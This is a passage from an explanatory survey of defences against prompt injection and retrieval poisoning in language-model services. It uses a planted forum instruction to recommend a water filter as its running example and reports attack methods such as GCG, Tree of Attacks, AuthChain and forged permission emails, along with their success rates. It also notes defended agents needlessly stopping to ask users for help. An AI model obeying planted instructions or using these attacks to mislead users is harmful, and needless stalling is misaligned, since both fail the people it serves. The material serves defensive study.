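StruQ did less well against optimised attacks, in which software adapts the planted text to each case. Tree of Attacks with Pruning uses a language model to rewrite the planted instruction over about 100 queries. StruQ cut this attack's success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama-7B, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral-7B. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which requires access to the model's internals, searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. It still succeeded in more than half of cases. A forum poster can't run GCG directly on a closed commercial model, so its success rate is closer to a worst case than to what we should expect in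 practice.

### SecAlign: training on the wrong reply as well

StruQ shows the model a good reply but not the bad one. A model can write an enormous number of different replies, so making the good one more likely may do little to suppress the one the attacker wants. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore train on pairs of replies. One of their examples has these parts:

- The instruction asks for a Python function for the task in the data.
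- The data asks whether a number is prime, followed by a planted question about whether dinosaurs exist.
- The preferred reply is the Python function.
- The rejected reply is that dinosaurs are extinct.

The training minimises

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)])

where x is the input, y₊ the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. σ again maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. Nobody has to judge the replies by hand, because each one is simply the stock answer to one of the two instructions.

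The original tests found no loss of general quality. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found a large loss when it applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and tested the model as an agent. Without an attack, the model completed 6% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 60% before the training. SecAlign had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in AgentDojo could be the user's request. In one example, the user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and the model returned an empty reply.

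Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. It also takes both the preferred and the rejected replies from the original model instead of an older one, so that training changes the model's style less. In one example, the instruction is to give a recipe for the dish named in the data, which contains the word "omelette" next to a planted question about the origins of yoga. The original model's omelette recipe is the preferred reply, and its answer about yoga is the rejected one.

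After this training, Llama 3.3 70B completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks. The researchers traced the improvement to fewer failed and repeated tool calls, but could not explain why these calls decreased. Three other models' scores fell by one or two points.

The table compares the three methods on test cases from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday requests.

| Training | Model | Simple attacks, before and after | Optimised attacks, before and after |
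|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-7B | 96% → 1% | 97% → 58% |
| SecAlign | Llama 3 8B | Over 50% → 0% | 97% → 8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 96% → 0.5% | 98% → 47% |

The 8% for SecAlign looks optimistic. Meta-SecAlign reports that when newer models were trained with the SecAlign method, GCG succeeded 29% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 54% on Llama 3.3 70B. The models and input formats differed from the original test, but a designer should probably expect results closer to these. All three methods work very well against simple attacks.

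### Ranking who may give instructions

A real service has more than two kinds of text. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed ranking them, with the system message first, then the user's messages and then the output of tools such as web search. OpenAI, where they worked, later added a level for application developers between system and user.

Researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it was consistent with the higher-ranked ones. If the system message sets up a car salesman bot, the model should accept a user's request to speak Spanish but reject an order to become a gardening helper. The rule for search results was stricter, and the model was trained to ignore every instruction in them. In one kind of training example, an attacking model inserts a polite request for a link to some website into the results, and the target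 is the answer GPT-3.5 Turbo would have given without the request.

The training improved resistance by up to 63% in tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Explaining the ranking in the system message, without training, worked much less well.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a formal version of the rule. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the system message. Then

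Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In other words, the model follows an instruction at each level if it can do so without breaking one from a higher level.

This rule is too permissive for web search. The user asked which filter removes more lead, and "B" is a possible answer. The forum thread's instruction to recommend B therefore doesn't conflict with any higher-ranking instruction, and the rule would allow it, unless the question itself counts as a request for the best-supported answer. The blanket rule that Wallace and colleagues used for search results avoids this problem. An operator could also try to prevent it by stating in the system message that pages have no authority to give instructions.

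OpenAI's training set for the four-level ranking is also called IH-Challenge. Each task contains a rule that a short program can check, such as that the reply must include the word "kiwi". During training, an attacking model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the model being trained break the rule, tries it on that model's current version, and revises it. The model being trained earns a reward if its reply still follows the rule. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model fails these tasks if it refuses.

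### Results for leading models

These test results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. OpenAI paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after IH-Challenge training, with bounties for success. An attack succeeded if the model broke the higher-ranked rule.

| Version | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 36.2% |
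| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% |

The monitor is the same model, used a second time to check each reply. Without the monitor, only about 0.4% of individual attempts succeeded after training. A test that allowed one attempt per task would probably have reported a rate below 1%. Someone who plants an instruction on a forum can also try repeatedly, by asking the service a question, reading the answer and editing the post, though this may be slow if the service takes time to pick up changes. The comparison is loose because the attackers in the study were trying to break simple rules, like the one about "kiwi", and did not have to hide instructions in web pages.

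Defenses look stronger when tested against fixed attacks. The share of planted instructions that GPT-5-Mini resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test.

The extra safeguards also became less useful after training. Repeating the operator's instruction after the lower-ranked text, or having a second model rewrite the reply, had helped the original GPT-5-Mini. With the trained model, such safeguards added little resistance to fixed attacks and reduced quality more than before, and some also weakened resistance. The monitor still slowed an attacking model that learned from its failures.

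The Meta-SecAlign paper also tested larger commercial models with their built-in defences on. It put the planted instructions in tool output, which the models should treat as untrusted.

| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| WASP (web browsing) | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| AlpacaFarm (text tasks) | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
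| SEP (text tasks) | 52.6% | 74.6% | 4.0% |

For AlpacaFarm and SEP, the researchers tried six ways of strengthening the planted instruction. None of the attacks in the table was tailored to the model it was used against.

The SEP results are the most worrying for an answer service. SEP tests whether a model separates instructions from data in ordinary text tasks, which are closer to writing an answer from web pages than to making a bank transfer. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the commercial models did so badly on it. Perhaps their makers trained mainly against harmful actions, and the models still treat a harmless-looking extra request, such as one to recommend filter B, as part of the job. Both companies have since released newer models, so these numbers may no longer hold, but a low rate on an agent benchmark doesn't show that a model will ignore such a request.

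Recent open models also differ widely in how well they resist attacks before any extra training. In the October 2026 tests by Dhouib and colleagues, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.5% of the time on Gemma 4 12B but only 5.8% on Qwen3.8 27B. A low rate can also mean that the agent is bad at completing tasks in general. Attacks on Nemotron succeeded 11.7% of the time, but it completed only about half of the tasks when nobody was attacking.

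### What happens to the forum thread

Even if the training works perfectly and the model ignores the instruction on page 9, it still reads the users' praise of B, and most of the pages that name a filter still favour B. SecAlign and its successors train the model to reply as it would have without the planted instruction, even if that reply is wrong.

A person who noticed the instruction might trust the rest of the thread less. These methods do not teach the model to do that, because the target reply comes from a version of the data without the instruction. Leaving trust unchanged may be fair to the honest forum users in this case, but it would be too lenient when a page's author wrote both the instruction and the praise.

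An attacker can also replace the order with a claim, for example that experienced plumbers always choose B for lead. This training is not meant to stop planted evidence of that kind.

### When the user wants the model to follow a page

Some instructions in outside text are legitimate. A user might ask an assistant to apply a checklist from a company document, or to complete a task by following the steps on a website. Training a model to ignore instructions in data can make it worse at such tasks.

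Dhouib and colleagues give the example of an agent changing a password. The website sends a verification code, which the agent can look up with its tools. The original model found the code and finished the task. The defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to complete the task without further help.

The researchers found such failures after training that resembled StruQ's and after Meta-SecAlign, which they call SecAlign++. They measured the cost on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside text can contain instructions that the agent needs to follow. With Gemma 4 12B, the results were:

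| Training | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 77.3% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

The loss on AgentDyn is much larger than the Meta-SecAlign team's own tests would suggest. Those tests did not include AgentDyn, so they may have missed the tasks where the training does the most harm.

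RAISED, the researchers' own method, uses training tasks in which a tool's output contains both a necessary step and a planted instruction. The researchers train a copy of the model to give each next token the same probability as the original did when the planted instruction was absent, so the copy learns to keep following the necessary step. The attacks in these tests did not adapt to the defence, so the 1.6% is weak evidence of how the method would perform against a more persistent attacker.

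Training can also lower the general quality of a model's replies. After IH-Challenge training, GPT-5-Mini's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model, o1, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%. When Guo and colleagues trained the model without the tasks that penalise needless refusals, it resisted slightly more attacks but refused far more harmless requests.

A service that only answers questions should lose less than an agent does. If a user asks how to install filter A, the model has to report the steps in the manual, not carry them out. Training may even help it report instructions. Meta-SecAlign found that Llama 3.3 70B correctly reworded commands without carrying them out 79% of the time after training, compared with 20% before.

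The protection also depends on the text being labeled correctly. If a user pastes the forum thread into the chat, the planted instruction becomes part of the user's message, and a model trained to obey the user has no marker showing which part a stranger wrote.

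## Separating instructions by the design of the model or the system

Training alone does not stop persistent attackers. Developers can also change the model so that it receives the operator's words in a different form from words on a page, or split the system so that the component in charge never reads the pages. Splitting the system can guarantee limits on what a page can make it do, but not that the page's claims are true. The strictest designs also discard most of what a page contains.

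### Rotating the text of a page

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that its later layers process. An ordinary model gives the word "choose" the same embedding in the operator's instructions as in a forum post. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token a second embedding for use in data, made by rotating the original by 90 degrees.

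With only two numbers, the rotation is

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

ASIDE changes the embedding of each word in a page. It groups the embedding's thousands of numbers into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow, and turns the arrow by a right angle without changing its length. For example, if a pair for "choose" is (3, 1) in an instruction, it becomes (−1, 3) in a page. The distances between words in the page stay the same, which should let the model reuse what it has already learned about their meanings.

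The service's software selects which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, so nothing written in a page, including a forged delimiter, can switch the rotation off.

An earlier method, instructional segment embedding (ISE), adds a learned list of numbers to every data token instead. An offset of (0.5, −0.2), for example, would move "choose" from (3, 1) to (3.5, 0.8). The effect of this offset seems to fade inside the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer with either method. In later layers, its accuracy with ISE fell to roughly what it was with an ordinary model, while its accuracy with ASIDE remained the highest.

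Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and replies, none containing attacks. For comparison, they gave standard versions of the models the same training but put special tokens around the data, much as StruQ does.

SEP, a set of 9,160 tasks, measures how well a model separates instructions from data. The tester adds an unrelated request to the instructions in one run and to the data in another. A model scores well if it carries out the request in the instructions but not the one in the data, so higher is better, unlike with the SEP attack success rates in the previous section. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points. On Qwen3 8B, for example, ASIDE raised it from 45% to 71%, while ISE lowered it to 35%.

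The results were less consistent for utility and for resistance to attacks. In the table, utility is how often the model carries out the legitimate instructions in SEP. The attacks come from the StruQ paper and count as successful if the reply contains the word "hacked".

| Model | Utility, standard → ASIDE | Attack success rate, standard → ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.8% → 39.1% | 44.3% → 43.7% |
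| Llama 2 13B | 60.3% → 61.9% | 45.3% → 31.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% → 63.0% | 43.3% → 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% → 72.6% | 60.3% → 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.9% → 66.3% | 47.0% → 8.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0% → 25.3% | 33.4% → 9.6% |

Two of the six models hardly improved against these attacks. Mistral improved a lot, but it also followed far fewer legitimate instructions, and a model that follows fewer instructions overall will also follow fewer planted ones. Zverev and colleagues suspect that the utility measure is unreliable, because Mistral's score on another test of reply quality rose slightly. All six models improved on the text tasks in BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, web pages and tables. The average attack success rate on those tasks fell from 14.7% to 4.9%.

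In one experiment, an ASIDE model obeyed almost twice as many planted instructions when researchers left the embeddings of those instructions unrotated and changed nothing else. This is good evidence that the rotation itself is responsible for the model's resistance to them.

Still, StruQ and SecAlign, which do train on attacks, stopped nearly all simple attacks. Adding that training to ASIDE might work better than either alone, but Zverev and colleagues did not try it, and they tested only fixed attacks. A service that rents a closed model from another company can't change how the model represents tokens.

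*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that if a marking is reversible, some possible model will treat marked text exactly as another model treats unmarked text. The paper analyses spotlighting, but the proof also applies to ASIDE because its rotation is reversible. Whether ASIDE protects a particular model therefore depends on what that model learned in training, and only testing can show whether it does.

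### Keeping pages away from the model in charge

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools such as email. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes work between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. It then requests a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model. The controller stores the summary as VAR2, and the privileged model tells it to show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model receives the names VAR1 and VAR2 but not their contents, so an instruction in the email can't make it delete the inbox.

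This design protects the user's inbox but not the summary, because the model that read the email also wrote the summary. According to Dongol, an injection can't add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong. But an attacker targeting an answer service wants a wrong answer. If a service summarised the water filter pages this way, the planted instruction could make the quarantined model recommend B, and the controller would show that recommendation to the user.

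CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, builds on Willison's pattern. As Willison describes it, CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program and checks the data going into and out of each step. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a program, which reads today's calendar entries, has a model format them and emails the result to the user's boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can change the email's contents but not its recipient.

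CaMeL also tags data so that software can control where it goes. This matters for a company assistant that reads private notes alongside messages from outsiders. Dongol analysed a small system in which the quarantined model could include the user's notes in a reply to the attacker. Tags stopped the leak because the software blocked anything computed from the notes from being sent, but it also blocked legitimate replies.

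Tags offer less protection for answers based on the public web. Every such answer draws on pages that strangers wrote and goes to the user who asked, so a rule about where data may go blocks little. Dongol's security criterion covers only leaks of private data, so a system could meet it while recommending the wrong filter to every user.

### Ranking the parts of the input

Prompt Control-Flow Integrity (PCFI), the phrase-matching gateway that Alam and colleagues built, also divides each request into segments ranked by authority, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user and retrieved text. It labels each segment with its source. A forbidden phrase in user or retrieved text blocks the request only if the request also contains system or developer text for the phrase to override.

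Almost every real service has system text, so the ranking does little more than determine which segments the gateway searches. After the checks, the model still reads all the segments in one input, so PCFI doesn't separate instructions from data the way Willison's design does.

### A reader that can only fill in a form

Willison allowed one exception to his rule that the privileged model must never see the quarantined model's output. If the output is a choice from a fixed list of categories, software can check that it is on the list and safely pass it to the privileged model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general design. The quarantined model may return numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list to the privileged model, but no free text. The design also limits how many values it can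 return, because a long series of numbers could encode a message.

One of their tests, which used a shopping agent, is close to the water filter example. The reader gives each customer review a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for how relevant it is. The model that chooses the product receives the median scores and the number of reviews, but never the reviews themselves.

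They tested two other agents as well, and defined a successful attack differently for each:

| Agent | What counted as a successful attack | Attack success rate, before → after | Tasks completed without an attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | The agent visited the product it normally chose, then picked another | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | The agent's emails revealed private calendar entries | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
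| Fixing software bugs | The agent created a file that the attacker asked for | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The shopping test showed no loss of performance, but it could hardly have detected one. The benchmark had no reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o, and a task counted as complete if the product matched the requested features and price. The agent might have done just as well without reading the reviews.

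### The forum thread, reduced to one value

Now suppose the answer service uses a restricted reader for the water filters.

1. A planner that sees only the user's question asks which filter each page favours for removing lead. The permitted values are A, B and neither.
2. The reader opens page 9 by itself. It finds the users' praise for B and the planted instruction.
3. The reader returns B. Software confirms that B is a permitted value and would discard anything else.
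4. A writer that has seen none of the pages receives the ten values: four for A, five for B and one for neither.

The instruction can't reach the writer, so it can't make the writer add a link to a shop or discount the independent tests, and pages 1 to 4 still count for A. But the writer does receive the value B, which doesn't show whether the reader followed the instruction or reported what the forum users thought.

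That one value can decide the answer. If the forum users had been evenly split, a reader that ignored the instruction would have returned "neither", leaving four pages on each side. The instruction would have changed "neither" to B and given B a majority. The form also does nothing about pages 5 to 8, which all favour B because of the maker's own figures. The next section covers how to combine answers from separate pages.

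A designer could add a yes-or-no field for whether a page contains text addressed to AI systems, and give less weight to pages that do. The field's reliability would depend on the model reading the page. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to summarise emails and flag suspicious content. It flagged 90% of about 4,300 planted instructions, but only 55% after Meta-SecAlign training. Learning to ignore instructions seems to have made the model worse at reporting them. An attacker could also tell the model to answer "no", so the field would be a useful warning sign at best.

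The service should not ask the reader for facts that it can get elsewhere. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that planted data could hijack agents much as planted instructions do, for example by making a browsing agent click wherever the attacker wanted. They blame agents' failure to isolate trusted from untrusted data. An answer service can reduce this risk by taking a page's address and retrieval date from its own records. If it relied on the reader for these, the reader might label the website of B's maker as that of an independent laboratory.

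### Can the separation ever be complete?

Most of the defences so far depend on distinguishing instructions from ordinary text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this is the wrong distinction, because whether a system should act on a piece of text depends on the context. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The problem is whether the approval is real, not whether the email contains a hidden command. A system that ignores everything in outside text will also ignore genuine approvals.

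They also prove a result about cases that a system can't tell apart. Applied to the filters, suppose a page reports that an independent laboratory found B better at removing lead. The report might be true, or B's maker might have invented it, and the service sees exactly the same thing either way. Let p be the probability that it accepts the claim. Then

- if the claim is false, the chance of an error is p
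- if the claim is true, the chance of an error is 1 − p

These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Better training can't help, because the model has nothing to base the distinction on.

This result is correct but weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applies only if the service can't tell the two cases apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that verification can remove the ambiguity. In this example, the service could look for the report on the laboratory's own website. The proof also doesn't show how often such cases occur. The two researchers expect them to become more common as agents gain autonomy, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

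Their experiments do show that current models are easy to fool about context. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, trying to make it send a reply that the user had not authorised. With up to 45 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the emails it started from. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission. The best of these emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time. However, the assistant had instructions to send emails without asking the user first, which ruled out the most obvious check.

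Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can be reliably safe, but they argue that a system can be secure even if its model is not. Once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They achieve this by replacing general-purpose agents with ones restricted to a narrower range of tasks.

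This reply seems convincing for actions. If the component that can send emails never reads the forum thread, nobody has to decide whether "choose B for lead" is an order or a plumber's advice, because the form records B either way. The reply is only partly successful for the answer itself. A user who asks about water filters wants the pages to influence the answer, so a designer can't remove that influence and has to limit how much any one page counts.

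### What free-text answers lose

The writer in the filter example receives little more than the number of pages that favour each filter, so it can't include the facts that A's cartridges run out sooner, that one test used unusually soft water or that the maker of A recalled a batch last month. It also can't explain why the pages disagree, which would be the most useful thing to tell the user here, because every review that favours B repeats figures from B's maker.

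More fields would help, such as the percentage of lead removed and whether the page's author measured it. But someone has to think of these fields before the reader opens the pages, and a dishonest page could still cause the reader to fill them in wrongly. A question such as "What should I know before buying a water filter?" has no obvious list of fields.

Even a detailed form can leave out too much, as it did for the bug-fixing agent. The form had about 50 categories of bug and fields for the suspicious-looking files and lines and the role of each. A separate model used it to draft three repair plans. The agent fixed only 45% of the bugs, compared with 68% when it could read the reports. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the importance of ordinary language in the reports. They also needed considerable testing to settle on the form.

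A service could recover some of the detail by showing quotations that the writer never reads. The writer would leave a gap in the answer, and software would fill it with a passage from the page, as Willison's controller does with the email summary. The user would then see the test conditions or the recall notice, but might also see the attacker's sales pitch. The writer also could not check whether the quotation supported the answer. Willison warns that a link in such text could carry private data to an attacker if the user clicked it, so software should allow only links to approved addresses.

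The extra model calls also add expense and delay. A service that reads ten pages separately needs ten calls to the reader, plus calls to the planner and the writer. The extra calls may be worthwhile for a medical or financial question with a short list of possible answers. For open questions, most services will probably let the writer read the pages directly and accept that some planted instructions will reach it.

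## Answering from each page separately and counting votes

When a model reads ten pages together, one well-written false page can outweigh the other nine. A service can prevent this with isolated answering, in which the model answers separately from each page, or small group of pages, and software combines the answers. Each page then affects only one answer. For some questions, researchers can prove that no attack will change the result if the attacker controls only a few of the pages.

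### How one page can outweigh the rest

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AuthChain, an attack that plants one false document per question. The document covers every part of the question, so it looks like a complete answer, and it attributes the false claim to a suitable institution with a recent date. The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o, in a system that retrieved five documents. An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. The table gives averages over the six models.

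| Questions | Exposure | AuthChain success rate | PoisonedRAG success rate with one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 98% | 87.0% | 59.5% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 81.5% | 44.8% |
| Natural Questions | 94% | 77.8% | 56.2% |

In a follow-up, Chang and colleagues measured how much honest documents helped when they appeared alongside false ones. They chose 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without searching, and made false documents by replacing the right answer in genuine ones with a wrong answer. When three quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o's reply contained the wrong answer 2.5% of the time. That figure rose to 46.1% when the false documents also cited an authority.

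These rates probably overstate the danger, because they include replies that mentioned the false answer only to reject it. The models are also old. But the same preference appeared when the researchers improved the accurate documents. When three quarters of the documents were false, GPT-4o answered correctly 79.7% of the time with ordinary accurate documents and 88.2% with versions rewritten to cover the whole question. The model seems to respond to how complete a page looks as well as how many pages agree.

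Planting several pages helps attackers, but they rarely need more than one. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran PoisonedRAG against Llama 3 8B with five planted pages per question. The false answer appeared for 92 of 100 questions from Natural Questions, and in 91 of those cases at least one planted page could produce it without the other four.

### RobustRAG

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned isolated answering into a system called RobustRAG. The system splits the k retrieved pages into groups of neighbours in the ranking, with one page per group by default, and the model answers from each group separately. A planted page can corrupt only its own group's answer, because the model never reads the groups together.

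For multiple-choice questions, the software only has to count votes. Free-text answers are harder to combine, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. Asking a model to read and summarise all the answers would bring back the original problem, because the attacker's answer could contain a new instruction. RobustRAG has two methods that avoid this problem.

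The first is keyword aggregation:

1. The model answers from each group, or replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant.
2. Software discards the "I don't know" replies, leaving n answers.
3. It extracts keywords and short phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count.
4. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold.
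5. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, in alphabetical order, without reading any pages.

The threshold is

μ = min(αn, β)

where α is the share of the answers that must contain a keyword, and β stops the requirement from rising too high when there are many answers. For short factual answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With ten answers, a keyword therefore has to appear in at least two of them, and one planted page can't introduce a new word.

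Keywords lose too much of a longer answer, so the second method, decoding aggregation, combines the answers while the model is writing. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. RobustRAG obtains these probabilities separately for each group and adds them up. Let p₁ and p₂ be the totals for the two leading tokens. If

p₁ − p₂ > η

the system writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose with no retrieved pages at all. It then repeats the process for the next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so each planted page can add at most 1 to any token's total.

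For short answers, the researchers set η to 0. For biographies they tried 1 and 4, because a model can predict many words of a sentence without the retrieved pages. A higher η gives an attacker less influence but makes the answer depend more on what the model learned in training. The method requires access to token probabilities. The researchers did not try it with GPT-3.5 because they would have needed a separate request for every token.

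### When a vote is provably safe

The proof is simplest for a majority vote with one page per group. Suppose an attacker adds k' pages to the search results. These push out the k' lowest-ranked honest pages and leave the top k − k' in place. Let V₁ and V₂ be the number of votes that the winner and the runner-up receive from the remaining honest pages.

The attacker can't change those votes. The worst possible attack gives all k' new votes to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if

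V₁ − V₂ > k'

With one planted page among ten, nine honest pages remain. If they vote 5–3 with one abstention, the planted page can only narrow the result to 5–4, so the winner is certified. If they vote 4–3 with two abstentions, the attacker can force a 4–4 tie, so the winner is not certified. This holds whether the planted page contains false evidence, an instruction or both. A certified winner counts towards certified accuracy only if it is also the right answer.

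An attacker who edits a page the service already retrieves, as in the Reddit experiments described earlier, is more dangerous than one who adds a page. Each edit can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, so the winner's lead among all ten pages must exceed 2k'. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with Mistral 7B, certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 71% against one added page and 59% against one edited page.

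Researchers calculate certified accuracy on test questions, where they know the right answer and which pages are honest. The operators of a live service know neither, but they can check how close the vote was. An answer that leads by more than k' votes among all the retrieved pages would still lead if any k' of those pages were removed.

### Keywords an attacker can and cannot control

The proof for keyword aggregation extends the same reasoning to every keyword in the honest answers. If the attacker has k' pages, the keywords fall into three groups:

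- Keywords with a count of at least μ always survive, because added pages can't lower a count.
- Keywords with a count below μ − k' never survive, because the attacker can't raise them far enough.
- Keywords in between survive only if the attacker repeats them.

Suppose the question is when filter A went on sale. Six honest pages give 2019, one mistakenly gives 2021, and two give "I don't know". The attacker controls the tenth page, so there are up to eight answers. The threshold is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so a year needs at least two answers to survive. The year 2019 always survives. The attacker can save 2021 by repeating it, but can't introduce 2016, which no honest page mentions.

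To certify a question, the researchers run the final step on every set of keywords that the attacker could produce, here {2019} and {2019, 2021}. They count the question as certified only if the model answers correctly every time. If the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, there are too many combinations to test, so the researchers treat the question as uncertified.

The published settings appear to leave a gap in this proof. If only five pages produce an answer, the threshold is 0.2 × 5 = 1, and a word that appears only in the attacker's answer survives. The certification procedure checks only words from honest answers, so it seems to miss this case, and some of the certified figures for short answers may be too high. A designer can close the gap by requiring every keyword to appear in more than k' answers, but the service would then fail to answer some questions that few pages cover.

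For decoding aggregation with η set to 0, the leading token's total from the honest pages must exceed the runner-up's by more than k' at every step. With a higher η, the attacker may be able to choose between the leading token and the no-retrieval token, so the researchers follow both branches and score the worst answer they reach. Some biographies had more than 1,000 possible versions, and in part of the tests the researchers scored a random 100, so those scores are estimates and do not prove anything about the worst case.

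### The original results

The 2024 tests gave small models, now well out of date, ten Google results per question, one of them planted. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, Mistral 7B answered 8% correctly without searching, 69% with ordinary retrieval, and 71% with keyword aggregation. With keyword aggregation, 38% of the questions were certified.

Accuracy stayed at 72% under two real attacks. Measured accuracy is normally higher than certified accuracy, which is only a lower bound.

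The attack success rate, the share of replies containing the attacker's chosen answer, fell from over 90% in the worst cases to about 10%. With Llama 2 7B on RealtimeQA, for example, planted instructions succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 12% with keyword aggregation and 5% with decoding aggregation.

The drop in answer quality without an attack varied more than these results suggest. GPT-3.5's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 65% to 56% with keyword aggregation. Biographies written by Mistral 7B scored 78 out of 100 with ordinary retrieval, 65 with keyword aggregation, and 71 or 63 with decoding aggregation, depending on η.

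The protection also weakened as the attacker planted more pages. More than half of the multiple-choice questions were still certified with three planted pages out of ten, but none of RealtimeQA's short-answer questions were certified with five planted pages.

### Later tests

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) retested RobustRAG in *Through the Stealth Lens* while developing a competing defence. They also planted one page out of ten. The table gives their results for keyword aggregation on RealtimeQA. Attack success again means that the attacker's answer appeared in the reply.

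| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | Planted instructions succeeded, before → after | Planted evidence succeeded, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72.0% → 56.0% | 26.6% → 6.0% | 23.4% → 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% → 61.0% | 14.0% → 7.0% | 29.4% → 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 56.0% → 41.0% | 49.6% → 3.0% | 17.0% → 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% → 64.2% | 33.4% → 4.0% | 26.6% → 4.0% |

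The protection held up well, but clean accuracy fell much further than in the original tests. Mistral 7B lost 16 points, but Xiang and colleagues measured a gain of two. GPT-4o lost less than six points, and less than one on Natural Questions. Perhaps stronger models are better at answering from a single page, although four models are too few to be sure.

Dahal and Xiong adapted keyword aggregation to a system that retrieved five pages. They planted about one page per question and compared the answers with and without the defence. On HotpotQA, the defence prevented the false answer from appearing in 15 replies but caused it to appear in 15 others, so the total stayed at 60 out of 100. On Natural Questions, the total fell from 64 to 42.

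Most defence papers would report only the total, which hides that the defence gave some users a worse answer. One likely reason for the HotpotQA result is that its questions often need facts from two pages. If the model can't answer from any one legitimate page alone, it returns "I don't know" for each of them, leaving few votes to compete with the planted page's answer.

The number of pages may also matter. With five pages and an α of 0.2, the threshold is never more than one answer, so the filter discards nothing. If the adapted version kept the original settings, that would explain much of the result. A designer who retrieves fewer pages should raise α.

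### PRA-RAG: comparing sets of pages before answering

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, tried to get similar protection without asking the model for a separate answer from every page. Their system works on embeddings instead:

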